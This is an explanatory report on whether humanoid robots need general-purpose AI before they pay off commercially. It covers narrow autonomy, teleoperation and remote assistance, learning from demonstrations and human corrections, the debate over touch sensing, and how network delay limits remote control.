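# Whether humanoid robots need general-purpose AI before they are commercially valuable at scale

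## The question and the argument behind it

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a head, on either legs or a wheeled base. Most robots at work today look nothing like that. A typical industrial robot is a single arm that an engineer has programmed to weld the same joint on thousands of car frames.

The case for giving robots a human shape starts with the fact that people designed factories, warehouses and homes for the human body. A robot with the same proportions could climb the stairs, open the doors and reach the shelves without any rebuilding. In *Humanoid Robots* (2025), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot associations and makers in more than twenty countries, attributes the demand for a "quick, universal helper" to this fit.

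Humanoid robots' bodies have improved fast. In 2026 a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human ever has. A year earlier the fastest entrant took more than 20 seconds. But the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) argues that running and dancing are poor guides to useful work. Handling a bag of chips is harder than crossing a floor because the bag changes shape in the robot's hand, while the floor stays still. Most physical labour consists of handling such objects, and robots are still slow and easily disrupted when they do it.

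The commercial question is whether a robot with limited skills can earn more than it costs. Some roboticists and companies think it can, if software does a narrow job and a remote operator handles the software's mistakes. Others expect humanoids to stay marginal until AI can cope with new objects, places and tasks the way people do.

### Who moves the robot, and what the software has learned

Narrow autonomy is software that does one defined job in one kind of setting without human control. A Galbot robot works this way in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, which a writer for Understanding AI visited in May 2026. It takes boxes off a shelf one at a time and puts them in a chute for delivery workers. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, which the company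 said took five minutes.

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's body from a distance. Hired operators were apparently controlling Tesla's Optimus humanoids when they served drinks at a company event in October 2024. The robot maker 1X built a similar arrangement into its legged humanoid for the home, which it offered for $20,000. It told owners they could book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it did not yet know (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*).

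In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or a decision while the robot keeps control of its own movements. The driverless taxi company Waymo uses this method. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends a question to a human agent and can use or reject the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. No teleoperator could approach this ratio, because a teleoperator has to watch and control one machine for the whole task. The ratio also depends on the cars already driving well by themselves.

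People in the industry often use these terms inconsistently. The engineering body SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" in its standard on automated driving because the literature does not define it consistently (Connected Automated Driving, *Remote driving*, 2025). The market analysts at ABI Research write that all humanoids use teleoperation, but they count operators who only stand by in case something goes wrong. A claim that a humanoid "has a human in the loop" can therefore mean anything from an operator controlling it full-time to someone answering a question twice a day, and these have very different costs.

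Engineers train a robot foundation model on broad data so that it can turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They then usually train it further for a particular task using demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, often by teleoperating the robot. The startup Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out in this way, using 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data.

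Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. For example, a kitchen robot shows transfer if it can wash pans it never practised on. Rivière and Denain (2026) found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI. They advise readers not to assume it unless a developer has explicitly shown it.

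### Two meanings of "general"

General-purpose AI is AI that can do most tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones, without being trained for each. This definition leaves open whether the tasks include physical ones. A system could be general in digital work, able to write software, analyse a contract and plan a project, but unable to pick up a wet glass. It could also be a robot that cleans, cooks and carries things in any house but can't analyse a contract.

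*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how researchers and companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI), found that some definitions include physical tasks and others exclude them, in one case without explanation. The study treats the choice as a value judgement about which work matters. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and robot bodies, and learns new skills when its existing ones are inadequate, without anyone redesigning it for each task.

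Digital intelligence does not automatically bring the ability to control a robot's movements. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how well AI models could balance a pendulum, walk a legged robot and grasp objects with a robotic arm. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate network that converts high-level commands into coordinated joint movements.

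The same split appears in the most quoted forecasts. In mid-2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and February 2033 for the first "general" one, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041 for the latter. Both systems have to pass demanding tests of knowledge and language, but only the "general" system has to pass a robotics test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The 2028 estimate is therefore not a forecast of when a capable household robot will arrive.

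Even the later date is little guide to how robots would perform at work. The robotics test, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, and a single success is enough. An employer would need to know how often the robot fails, how long it takes and what it costs per hour, which can't be established from one finished model car. The gap of nearly five years between the two estimates also doesn't measure how far robotics lags, because the stronger question has harder requirements in other areas too, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine.

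It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a humanoid's commercial success as a sign that general-purpose AI is close. A humanoid that only moves plastic crates could be profitable years before any system builds the Ferrari.

### What would count as "commercially valuable at scale"

Much of the disagreement about humanoids comes from people holding different bars in mind, and there are at least three.

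The lowest is a **renewed contract**, in which a customer at one site has paid for the robots, watched them work, and chosen to pay again. Renewal matters more than the first signature because a company may fund a first trial from its innovation budget or for publicity, but by renewal its managers know how often the robot stops. A renewal doesn't show whether the robot's maker is losing money on the deal.

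A **paying fleet** is thousands of robots whose productive work covers its own cost without subsidy from governments or from investors willing to fund losses. Sales to laboratories for research or to venues for shows do not count towards it. *Humanoid robots*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a wide gap between today's pilots and this kind of viability, and reports that the successes so far involve predictable routes and repeatable tasks.

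The highest bar is **broad use**, in which robots do a large share of varied manual work, such as cleaning hotel rooms, repairing pipes, stocking shops and fitting kitchens. Most predictions of social upheaval assume broad use. A renewed contract at one car plant is very weak evidence for it, though it is sometimes cited as such.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that humanoids can reach at least a paying fleet without general-purpose AI needs six things to be true.

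1. Software can learn some paid jobs well enough. It has to work at a useful speed, for whole shifts, with failures rare enough that the customer keeps the robot.
2. Remote people can rescue most failures. Each occasion on which a robot needs a human to step in is a help call. If the usual failure is a dropped part under a machine or a robot lying on its side, someone on site has to walk over, and the remote worker is no use.
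3. One person can serve enough robots. The largest number that one person can keep working is the fan-out. It depends on how often the robots call and how long each call takes.
4. The work then costs less than a human's. The bill includes the robot, its repairs, its setup and the people behind it, set against what the robot actually gets done.
5. A humanoid does the job better than a cheaper specialised machine, such as a fixed arm, a conveyor or a wheeled cart.
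6. There are enough such jobs for scale. A robot that fits forty workplaces in the world is a fine small business and nothing more.

A renewed contract requires much less than the full list of premises. One site with one suitable job is enough, and premise 6 is not needed. A paying fleet requires all six. For broad use, premise 1 would have to cover most manual jobs instead of "some paid jobs", and software that could do most manual jobs would be hard to distinguish from general-purpose AI in the physical sense.

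The premises also depend on each other. Suppose a robot under constant teleoperation works at half human speed. Each hour of human-equivalent work then takes two hours of an operator's time, on top of the cost of the robot. If the software improves until one operator can supervise four such robots, the same work takes half an hour of operator time. Better software (premise 1) means robots need help less often, so each operator can supervise more of them (premise 3), which lowers the cost (premise 4). Weaknesses in the software therefore also undermine premises 3 and 4.

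In *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, Haoru Xue (2025) expects full autonomy in homes to take five to ten years and proposes selling supervised robots in the meantime. In Xue's example, a robot loads most of the dishwasher but cannot fit the biggest pot. A supervisor watching three to five robots takes over to load the pot, then goes back to watching, and the recording of the intervention becomes training data. The proposal follows the example of Tesla, which sold cars that people drove and collected driving data from them long before its software could drive.

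Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, goes further and proposes selling the robot as a body for remote workers. Operators miles away would use it to clean homes and hotels, and 1X would earn subscription income well before the autonomy matures. This proposal depends little on premises 1 and 3 but heavily on premise 4, because every hour of cleaning still takes at least an hour of somebody's labour. The saving would have to come from the worker being elsewhere, through lower wages, no travel, or access to places too dangerous or remote for a person. Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the humanoid maker Foundation, doubts that a company relying on teleoperation alone could ever run a large fleet. Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation*, which quotes Pathak, favours robots that do most of the work themselves and call a human for unusual cases.

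### The opposing argument

The opponents can accept that a humanoid could learn a narrow job, but they argue that narrow jobs are the wrong ones for a humanoid.

The argument is roughly that a job uniform enough for narrow autonomy is usually uniform enough for a simpler machine, and engineers automated such jobs long ago where the volume justified the effort. People still do the remaining jobs because the objects, the surroundings and the tasks keep changing. Those are the jobs where a human shape would be worth paying for, but they require an ability to transfer skills to new situations that current software lacks. Remote helpers do not fill the gap, because a robot that meets something new every few minutes needs help so often that it soon has its own full-time operator. On this view, premises 1 and 5 are each true of some jobs, but hardly ever of the same job.

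Understanding AI states the central step of the argument explicitly, and adds that nearly every current humanoid deployment involves too much variation for conventional automation but not so much that today's AI fails. Rivière and Denain judge the humanoid form "rarely the best suited" for industrial work and expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot that has learned only one task. ABI Research makes the strongest claim, that the logic, adaptation and spatial awareness humanoids need are defining attributes of AGI. But it also says that humanoids assisted by teleoperation may prove viable in car factories, which are well controlled but still complex.

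Humanoid makers' own sales pitch supports the view that the robots need general-purpose AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot and a critic of the humanoid boom, quotes the chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure contrasting millions of specialised robots with a single humanoid "serving millions of tasks", a prospect Brooks does not believe in. If the reason to build a humanoid is that it can do everything, that reason does not apply to one that does a single task. Brooks also argues, Fortune (2026) reports, that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, because nobody has collected data on touch as they have on speech and images. That would limit robots with advanced AI as well as simpler ones.

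The opposing argument could fail in two ways. First, the band may be wider than it assumes. Rivière and Denain note that cheaper, more flexible robots might open automation to small firms that could never justify a custom assembly line, and an old building with stairs and narrow aisles may suit a humanoid even when the task is dull. The IFR seems to lean this way. In the longer text carried in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, it expects specialised machines to remain better at fast, precise work, but considers humanoids with a dedicated purpose "much closer to deployment" than general ones.

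The other is the step from "varied" to "general". A job can vary a good deal without requiring anything close to the full range of human ability. Galbot's robot transfers almost nothing it has learned to a new medicine, but if five minutes of training fixes that, a warehouse that adds a few products a week will lose little time. The same shortcoming would be maddening in a home, where the owner would have to retrain the robot for every new duvet. So the dispute is about how much variety the worthwhile jobs contain, and how cheaply retraining and remote help can cover it.

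### Why forecasters care

People often imagine that capable AI will come first and useful robots will follow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, first suppose a large leap in capability, after which humanoids or other mobile robots can do most manual tasks and demand becomes nearly unlimited. Manufacturing is then the limit, because each robot has to be built, whereas software can be copied for almost nothing.

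If the six premises hold, sales can grow before that leap. Factories, suppliers and repair crews would already be in place when better software arrived, and some of the robots already at work might need little more than an update. Those robots would also have spent years recording their own failures and rescues, the data that Xue says general physical ability requires. If the premises fail, the industry would have small production lines and little experience when the leap came, and would still need years to build factories.

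The answer also affects how to interpret sales figures. A boom in humanoid sales would be weak evidence that general-purpose AI is near if narrow robots can cover their costs, but strong evidence if only general-purpose robots can, provided buyers were putting the machines to work.

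## How a robot learns one job and improves from human corrections

Whether software can learn a paid job well enough depends on how developers teach it. They now usually work in a loop, in which they train a model on broad data, show it the job, let it try, step in when it fails, and train it again on the recordings. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete version of this loop, which Physical Intelligence used to teach a fixed pair of robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes for a factory.

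### The loop, step by step

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot, along with images and text from the web. The company took a year to gather about 10,000 hours for its first model, according to the roboticist Chris Paxton in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* (2025). The resulting robot foundation model outputs joint movements 50 times a second. After pretraining, it can attempt many tasks but does few of them dependably.

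A robot that will only ever assemble boxes may still benefit from training first on tasks like laundry and coffee making. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute compared specialist models, each trained on a single task, with a model pretrained on many tasks and then trained further for each one. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. So a robot with narrow autonomy may still rely on broad training, in which case a company that wants to teach it one job depends on somebody having recorded many others. The finding matters less for the jobs robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking, because those are simple enough for purpose-built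 software.

The next step is to demonstrate the job itself while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. This takes far less data than pretraining. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks in a set of household challenges, which included opening a lock with a key.

Developers often have to repeat this step for each new workplace, because a different table or arrangement of objects can worsen the robot's performance. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work this takes and tested a way to reduce it. A robot arm had to put a blue block into a red bowl, and 100 teleoperated demonstrations brought a pretrained model to 86.7% success. The researchers then filmed the workspace for a minute, built a simulated copy and had planning software generate 1,000 demonstrations inside it, which brought the same model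 to 93.3%. Each figure comes from 15 attempts, so the difference is one successful attempt. The time savings are better established. The simulation took 36 minutes to set up and then a few seconds per demonstration, so even counting setup, it was faster than a human operator after 73 demonstrations. So far the method handles only rigid objects on a still tabletop.

Further training then adjusts the model until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. This produces a specialist, though often a poor one. Reliability averaged about 52% across Physical Intelligence's household challenges. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained wheeled humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot to do five tabletop jobs, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories. After training on demonstrations alone, the robots succeeded 36.3% of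 the time on average.

The robot practises by attempting the job repeatedly while a person watches, marks each attempt as a success or failure, resets the scene and sometimes takes over. For box assembly, Physical Intelligence gathered 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which an expert intervened, then gathered as many again for a second round.

Once the robot is at work, each call for help can produce the same kind of recording, provided the need for help is detected. During a trial, the person watching can see when the robot needs help. A robot working alone may fail to detect a problem, because the models that generate movements typically don't check whether the job got done. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia system for running fleets of factory robots, adds a second model that periodically assesses progress from the camera images. If it detects a failure,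 the robot can try again, and after repeated failures the system can call a human operator.

Finally, the developers retrain the model on the demonstrations, the solo attempts and the corrections together. They load the new version onto the robots and repeat the cycle.

### Why copying people is not enough

Engineers call training on demonstrations imitation learning. The model learns to predict what the person would do in the situation the cameras show. Unlike a mistake in labelling a photo, a mistake in movement changes the model's next input. If the robot moves its hand a centimetre too far left, the cameras show a position that a skilled demonstrator's hand was rarely in. The recordings contain little about what to do there, so the next prediction is worse and the hand strays further.

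If a job takes *T* decisions and the model makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each one, a robot that recovers immediately makes about *εT* bad decisions per attempt. If it never recovers, a mistake at step *t* also spoils the remaining *T* − *t* steps, and the expected number of bad decisions is about *εT*²/2. With 100 decisions and one mistake per thousand, that is 5 bad decisions per attempt instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of the job doubles the number of bad decisions for a robot that recovers and quadruples it for one that can't.

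Long jobs are also hard because every stage has to succeed. Yu and colleagues' robot had to place a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in a box and then close the lid. If the six stages fail independently, a robot that gets each stage right 96% of the time packs only about 78% of its boxes correctly. To pack 98% correctly, it has to get each stage right 99.7% of the time.

Imitation is also limited because a perfect copy performs only as well as the demonstrator. Teleoperators control an awkward machine and make mistakes. In the same study, the six people who teleoperated the robots for comparison succeeded in only about 81% of attempts.

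### From corrections to reinforcement learning

The standard remedy dates from 2011, when Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". They let the half-trained model take control and had an expert supply the right action for each situation it reached. They added those answers to the data, retrained the model and repeated the process. The data then covers the situations the model gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes, and in theory the damage grows roughly in proportion to *T* again instead of *T*². A 2019 variant called HG-DAgger is more practical for robots. A person watches and takes over only when the robot needs correcting, and the recording of the takeover becomes the new data.

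When Yu and colleagues applied corrections of this kind across their fleet, using a method called HG-DAgger, the average success rate rose from 36.3% to 81.0%, the largest gain of any step in their training.

But the method depends on the people doing the correcting. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot disrupts its work, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. Supervision is also hard to scale. In the AgiBot study, adding robots eventually stopped helping on two of the harder jobs and made results worse on a third. The researchers suggest that the operators may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots.

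Reinforcement learning uses outcomes as well as corrections. The robot learns which actions led to success and how quickly, whether a human or the robot chose them. Physical Intelligence's method uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate from camera images how many steps remain until the job is done. If the critic estimates 100 steps and then, ten steps later, estimates 80, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate, so the software tags those actions as good. It tags actions that put the robot behind the estimate as bad. Human corrections are always tagged as good. The main model trains on all the actions and their tags, and when the robot is working, the software prompts the model to produce good actions.

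After practice, the arms finished more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as before, and they failed about half as often. They made espresso for 13 hours straight. Box-assembly output, however, fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

### Correcting a whole humanoid body

Physical Intelligence ran those experiments on a pair of arms with simple grippers. A humanoid is harder to take over because the operator must also control a waist, a neck and two jointed hands. *ROVE* (2026), a June study from the Chinese carmaker XPENG's robotics division and three universities, found that this difficulty can ruin the corrections. The researchers taught XPENG's IRON humanoid to erase marks from a whiteboard and to put bread into a toaster.

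An operator can often correct a robot arm by moving a matching arm, which the robot copies. Taking over the humanoid was much clumsier. When the robot neared failure, a supervisor paused it. An operator wearing a VR headset then matched the robot's pose with their own body and fingers, as closely as they could, before the supervisor handed over control. The match was never exact, because the software translated human movements imperfectly and the robot's joints had their own limits. The operator also got little or no sense of the forces on the robot's hands. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing the movement that was already going wrong.

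*ROVE* therefore divides each corrected episode into three stages:

1. **Rollout:** the robot works alone.
2. **Adaptation:** the operator has control but is still getting used to the robot's posture.
3. **Recovery:** the operator makes real progress and finishes the job.

HG-DAgger treats everything the operator does as an example to copy, including fumbling. The XPENG team instead deducted one point for each step and 500 for a failed solo attempt. They also deducted 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, as if the attempt had failed there. The critic therefore learns that everything up to that moment, including the operator's fumbling, was going badly and that the recovery was worth copying. The timing of the penalty seems to matter. In one comparison, the researchers moved it earlier, to the moment of takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery. Success on the whiteboard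 task fell from 13 of 20 attempts to 10 of 20.

*ROVE* makes its critic deliberately optimistic. An ordinary critic learns the average result from each situation, which understates what a good recovery can achieve because many of the recorded attempts were poor. *ROVE* therefore gives results better than the critic predicted a weight of 0.7 and worse ones a weight of 0.3. For each job, the critic also trained on 180 first-person videos of people doing the work, half of them failures. It can learn from video without robot data because it scores situations rather than motor commands. The software then tags the best-scoring 30% of actions as good, whether the robot or a person produced them.

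Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. The robot started with 225 demonstrations for the whiteboard and 220 for the toaster, and each round added between 69 and 104 episodes per job. People controlled the robot for about a quarter of the time in the whiteboard episodes and under 5% of the time in the toaster episodes. A robot trained with HG-DAgger on the same kind of episodes did worse than one trained only on demonstrations. The demonstration-only robot often moved hesitantly, as its operators had.

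This seems to contradict the AgiBot study, in which HG-DAgger produced most of the improvement. The most likely explanation is that the takeovers differed in difficulty. Yu and colleagues' operators controlled two arms at a table, and the researchers discarded the first moments of each takeover to keep hesitation out of the data.

The XPENG results come from 20 whiteboard attempts and 30 toaster attempts per version, and the robot did not have to walk while working. They are good evidence that human corrections can improve a humanoid's performance, but a robot that fails on one in five whiteboard marks would need help throughout the day.

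### Can paid work finance autonomy?

Some advocates of early deployment expect the loop to pay for itself, because customers who pay for half-autonomous robots also fund the training data. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* argues that a company could collect data at no net cost, or even at a profit, if customers buy before autonomy works. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical side as a "data flywheel", in which more robots produce more experience, which improves the model they all share.

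There is good evidence that robots improve when they share experience. Wang and colleagues ran one model on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots doing eight jobs, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea. Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours across the fleet, brought the average score to 0.95. The score on the four longest jobs, which take three to five minutes each, rose from 0.79 to 0.91. It includes partial credit for clumsy or incomplete work, so it isn't a plain success rate.

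Yu and colleagues removed the human corrections after their robots had reached an average success rate of 81.0%. From then on, the robots learned only from each other's successes. Whenever a robot failed, software searched the fleet's successful runs for moments similar to roughly the last three seconds before the failure. The model then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments. Average success rose to 97.3%, measured on two robots that had contributed no data.

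The commercial claim is harder to support because neither fleet was earning money from customers. People still labelled every outcome and reset every scene. Some of this work might not need people at a customer's site, where the next parcel arrives on its own and a scanner can confirm that its label is readable, but someone would still have to pick up any box the robot dropped.

Learning from corrections also requires a large fleet. With eight robots packing phones, the model ended up worse than the 79.2% it started with, perhaps because so few robots didn't produce enough varied successes to learn from. With 16 robots it reached 86.7%, and with 96 it reached 98.3%. A company with a handful of robots at its first customer would be in the worst position, paying for the most help calls while learning the least from them. Xue partly accepts a related objection, that a car is useful before it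 can drive itself but a robot has to be fairly capable before anyone will pay for it.

How much a fleet learns also depends on how often each failure happens. Packing a phone takes about two and a half minutes, so one robot can make 24 attempts an hour and 96 robots can make about 2,300. Suppose the model needs 100 examples of a failure to learn to avoid it. If the failure happens once in 100 attempts, the 96 robots collect enough examples in under five hours. If it happens once in 100,000 attempts, they need six months of running day and night, and eight robots need almost six years.

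Studies have mostly fixed failures that happen often. XPENG's operators kept intervening for the same reasons: the robot couldn't pick up the eraser, wiped in the wrong direction or missed the toaster slot several times in a row. Physical Intelligence's researchers targeted one recurring mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. They started each attempt with the shirt in a position that often caused this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

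That experiment also suggests that engineers can deal with a known rare failure by staging it as often as they like. They can't stage one that nobody has thought of, such as a supplier changing its packaging or a child's balloon drifting across the camera. Such events may be individually negligible but common as a group. If a thousand different mishaps each happen once in 100,000 attempts, together they stop the robot once in every hundred attempts, and fixing any one of them removes only a thousandth of the problem. Other failures, such as a lost sensor connection, have nothing to do with the model's skill, so more practice won't fix them. In the 96-robot run, a fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average.

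So deployment can plausibly pay for autonomy on the repetitive part of a job if the company has enough robots doing that job, though people, remote or on site, still have to handle the rare failures. Deployment may not pay for general-purpose robots. Paxton estimates that collecting enough data in one year for a general robot model would cost around $1 billion, and the data would have to be varied. A million recordings of the same crate would add little. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, says each step towards working with different objects and surroundings seems to take about ten times more data.

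### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks uses evidence about human hands to support the objection that training data lacks touch. Each hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see. Videos of people working don't record what their fingers felt, and teleoperated demonstrations record little more, because the operator feels almost nothing through the robot.

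Developers usually reply that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text once there was enough data. Brooks answers that engineers in those fields already knew how to capture the right signals. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

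Paxton agrees that touch is useful but denies that the industry has overlooked it. Figure built touch sensors into the hands of its Figure 03 humanoid, and 1X's NEO can estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. The Chinese startup Sharpa has shown a robot with touch sensors dealing blackjack, though a person was teleoperating it. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* also argues that reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because a robot practising alone can learn from its own sensors instead of relying on demonstrations from an operator who can't feel the object.

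Cameras have also proved a better substitute for touch than many roboticists expected. Brooks relied partly on Holson's list of what robots lacked, which included touch and force feedback. Holson had also devised 15 household challenges, several of which he thought would require robots to sense force. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of them using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can reveal forces indirectly, for example by showing a knife bend as it presses peanut butter into bread. The results show that robots can do such tasks without touch, though reliability on these same challenges averaged only about 52%.

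The AgiBot results are stronger evidence against the objection, at least for narrow jobs. The model received joint positions and images from one head camera and two wrist cameras, but no touch data. After practice, it succeeded in 97.5% of attempts at a job that included pushing a charging plug into a power strip, and in 93.3% of attempts at one that included tightening screws with a screwdriver. These robots handled the same kinds of object every time, whereas Brooks is mainly concerned with hands that can do whatever human hands can. The objection is therefore stronger against broad use than against a robot with one job.

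Even in a narrow job, touch could help a robot detect its failures. A plug that hasn't clicked into place may look the same to a camera as one that has. A robot without touch sensing would then move on without calling for help, and nobody would record a correction.

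## How people operate robots from a distance

When a robot calls for help, someone in another room or city has to move its hands. Premise 2 requires that person to succeed most of the time, and premise 4 requires them to be fairly quick. Their success and speed depend on the equipment connecting them to the robot.

### One command, there and back

In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (October 2026), Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues put a Unitree G1 on an active building site and had seated operators control it. The G1 is a small legged humanoid that many laboratories use.

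The operator wears a Meta Quest 3, a consumer virtual-reality headset that tracks the head and fingers. The operator's hands control the robot's hands, so foot pedals control its walking. Pushing both pedals forward makes the robot walk forward, pushing one makes it turn, and flaps on the pedals make it squat or stand. The operator can therefore walk the robot while it carries something. Many other systems copy the movements of the operator's whole body, so the operator has to walk as far as the robot does and squat whenever it squats. Operators of those systems still face much of the physical strain that remote work could have removed.

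Software then converts the positions of the operator's hands and fingers into angles for the robot's joints, a step engineers call retargeting. This is awkward because a human shoulder is a ball-and-socket joint, whereas a robot's is a series of motorised hinges, and the limbs differ in length. A conversion based only on geometry can produce movements that are jerky or would tip the robot over.

Even under constant human control, a humanoid needs software to keep it upright, because the operator can't feel it start to lean. On the building site, the pedals set only the walking speed and turning rate, and an Nvidia controller calculated what each leg motor should do.

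The operator sees through a stereo camera on the robot's neck, which turns with the operator's head, so the operator can look around for the trowel. The robot's hands have touch sensors, and the system records their readings as training data, but the operator feels nothing. The researchers list touch feedback as future work. Without it, the operator has to judge by eye whether the robot's fingers have closed on the handle, correct them if they haven't, and wait for the next picture.

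*GAE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Westlake Robotics and Westlake University in China, combined the conversion and the balancing in one model. The researchers started with more than 10,000 hours of human movement from motion capture, video and animation. They trained a first model on these movements in a simulation without disturbances, and it produced versions that the robot's body could perform. They then gave a second model the original human movements and rewarded it for matching the feasible versions, while they varied the physics and pushed the simulated robot around. Only the second model runs on the real robot. It takes the operator's movements directly, which removes the separate conversion step and its delay.

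In simulation, GAE followed 93.9% of the hardest movements, such as jumping, crawling and standing up, compared with 77.7% for SONIC, a leading open-source controller. A movement counted as a success if no tracked point on the body strayed more than 50 cm from its target. That is a reasonable test of whether a robot can stay upright and copy a kick, but a poor test of whether it could pick up a trowel.

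### How much delay a task can tolerate

Tracking the operator, sending the signal, computing a response and moving the motors all take time, so the robot copies a slightly outdated movement. GAE compensates by predicting the operator's current movement. During training, the researchers gave the model old observations of a person's movement but rewarded it for matching what the person was doing now. Operators can set it to predict up to 100 milliseconds ahead, in steps of 20.

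Prediction reduces accuracy somewhat. On the hardest movements, the success rate fell from 93.9% with no prediction to 92.1% when predicting 100 milliseconds ahead, and the average position error grew by about a quarter. The researchers also had two real G1 robots copy the same person. The one without prediction visibly lagged, while the one predicting 80 milliseconds ahead stayed closely in step.

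They then put the operator in Beijing and the robot in Hangzhou, about 1,300 km away. The robot waved, stepped, boxed, grasped a bottle and handled a cardboard box. Wang and colleagues give no network delay or success rate for this demonstration, so it shows that control over such a distance is possible but not how well it works. The distance is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because light covers 1,300 km of optical fibre in about 6.5 milliseconds. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, but tracking the operator's body and compressing video can easily take longer.

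Predicting the operator's movements keeps the robot in step with them, but the operator still sees the robot's surroundings late. If a glass starts to slip, the operator reacts to a delayed image, and a model can't predict that reaction before it begins.

Delay matters more when the robot moves quickly. A hand moving at 50 cm per second travels 5 cm during a 100-millisecond delay, enough to knock over a glass. At 10 cm per second, it travels 1 cm. Operators can make up for delay by moving slowly, or by moving a little and waiting for the picture to catch up. This works when the objects stay still, as in tidying a shelf or putting tools in a bin. It fails when the robot has to catch something, take parts off a fast conveyor or steady a person who stumbles. Rivière and Denain point out that walking tolerates more error than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses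 a room but not when it grasps a glass. Their most extreme example of delay is NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which had to fly itself because signals take minutes to reach Mars.

The connection can also drop. When GAE tested this by freezing the operator's signal mid-kick, the robot settled into a nearby balanced posture instead of holding its leg in the air. That prevents a fall, but the work stops until the connection returns. GAE's controller also has no camera input, so it can't adapt the robot's steps to stairs or obstacles, which GAE reports as a limit on where it can be used.

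### Control, takeover and advice

A company can have a remote person control the robot continuously, take over when it fails, or only give advice. The robot has to do more of the work well when the person does less.

Under continuous control, the robot needs only to balance and follow the operator, who supplies all the understanding of the job. This makes it the one arrangement that can work on a task nobody has trained the robot to do. It requires the operator's full attention and a fast connection throughout the task.

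With takeover on failure, the robot works alone until it gets stuck. It has to detect the problem, stop without dropping anything, and later resume from wherever the operator leaves it. The operator needs the same equipment as before and has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene in a few seconds. XPENG's operators often fumbled when taking over, even though they were skilled and expecting the call.

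Loki Robotics, which makes wheeled cleaning robots, offers a commercial example. Its robot has one arm and isn't a humanoid, but it does the kind of work people want humanoids for, such as carrying a rubbish bag through a building and down in a lift. The company told Rivière and Denain that its robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and that many unusual cases had required teleoperation. The robot took roughly ten times as long as a person to take out rubbish. Little public data exists on its performance, so it is unclear whether operators took over twice a shift or twice an hour. The shifts are still decent evidence that remote operators can keep a robot working in ordinary buildings.

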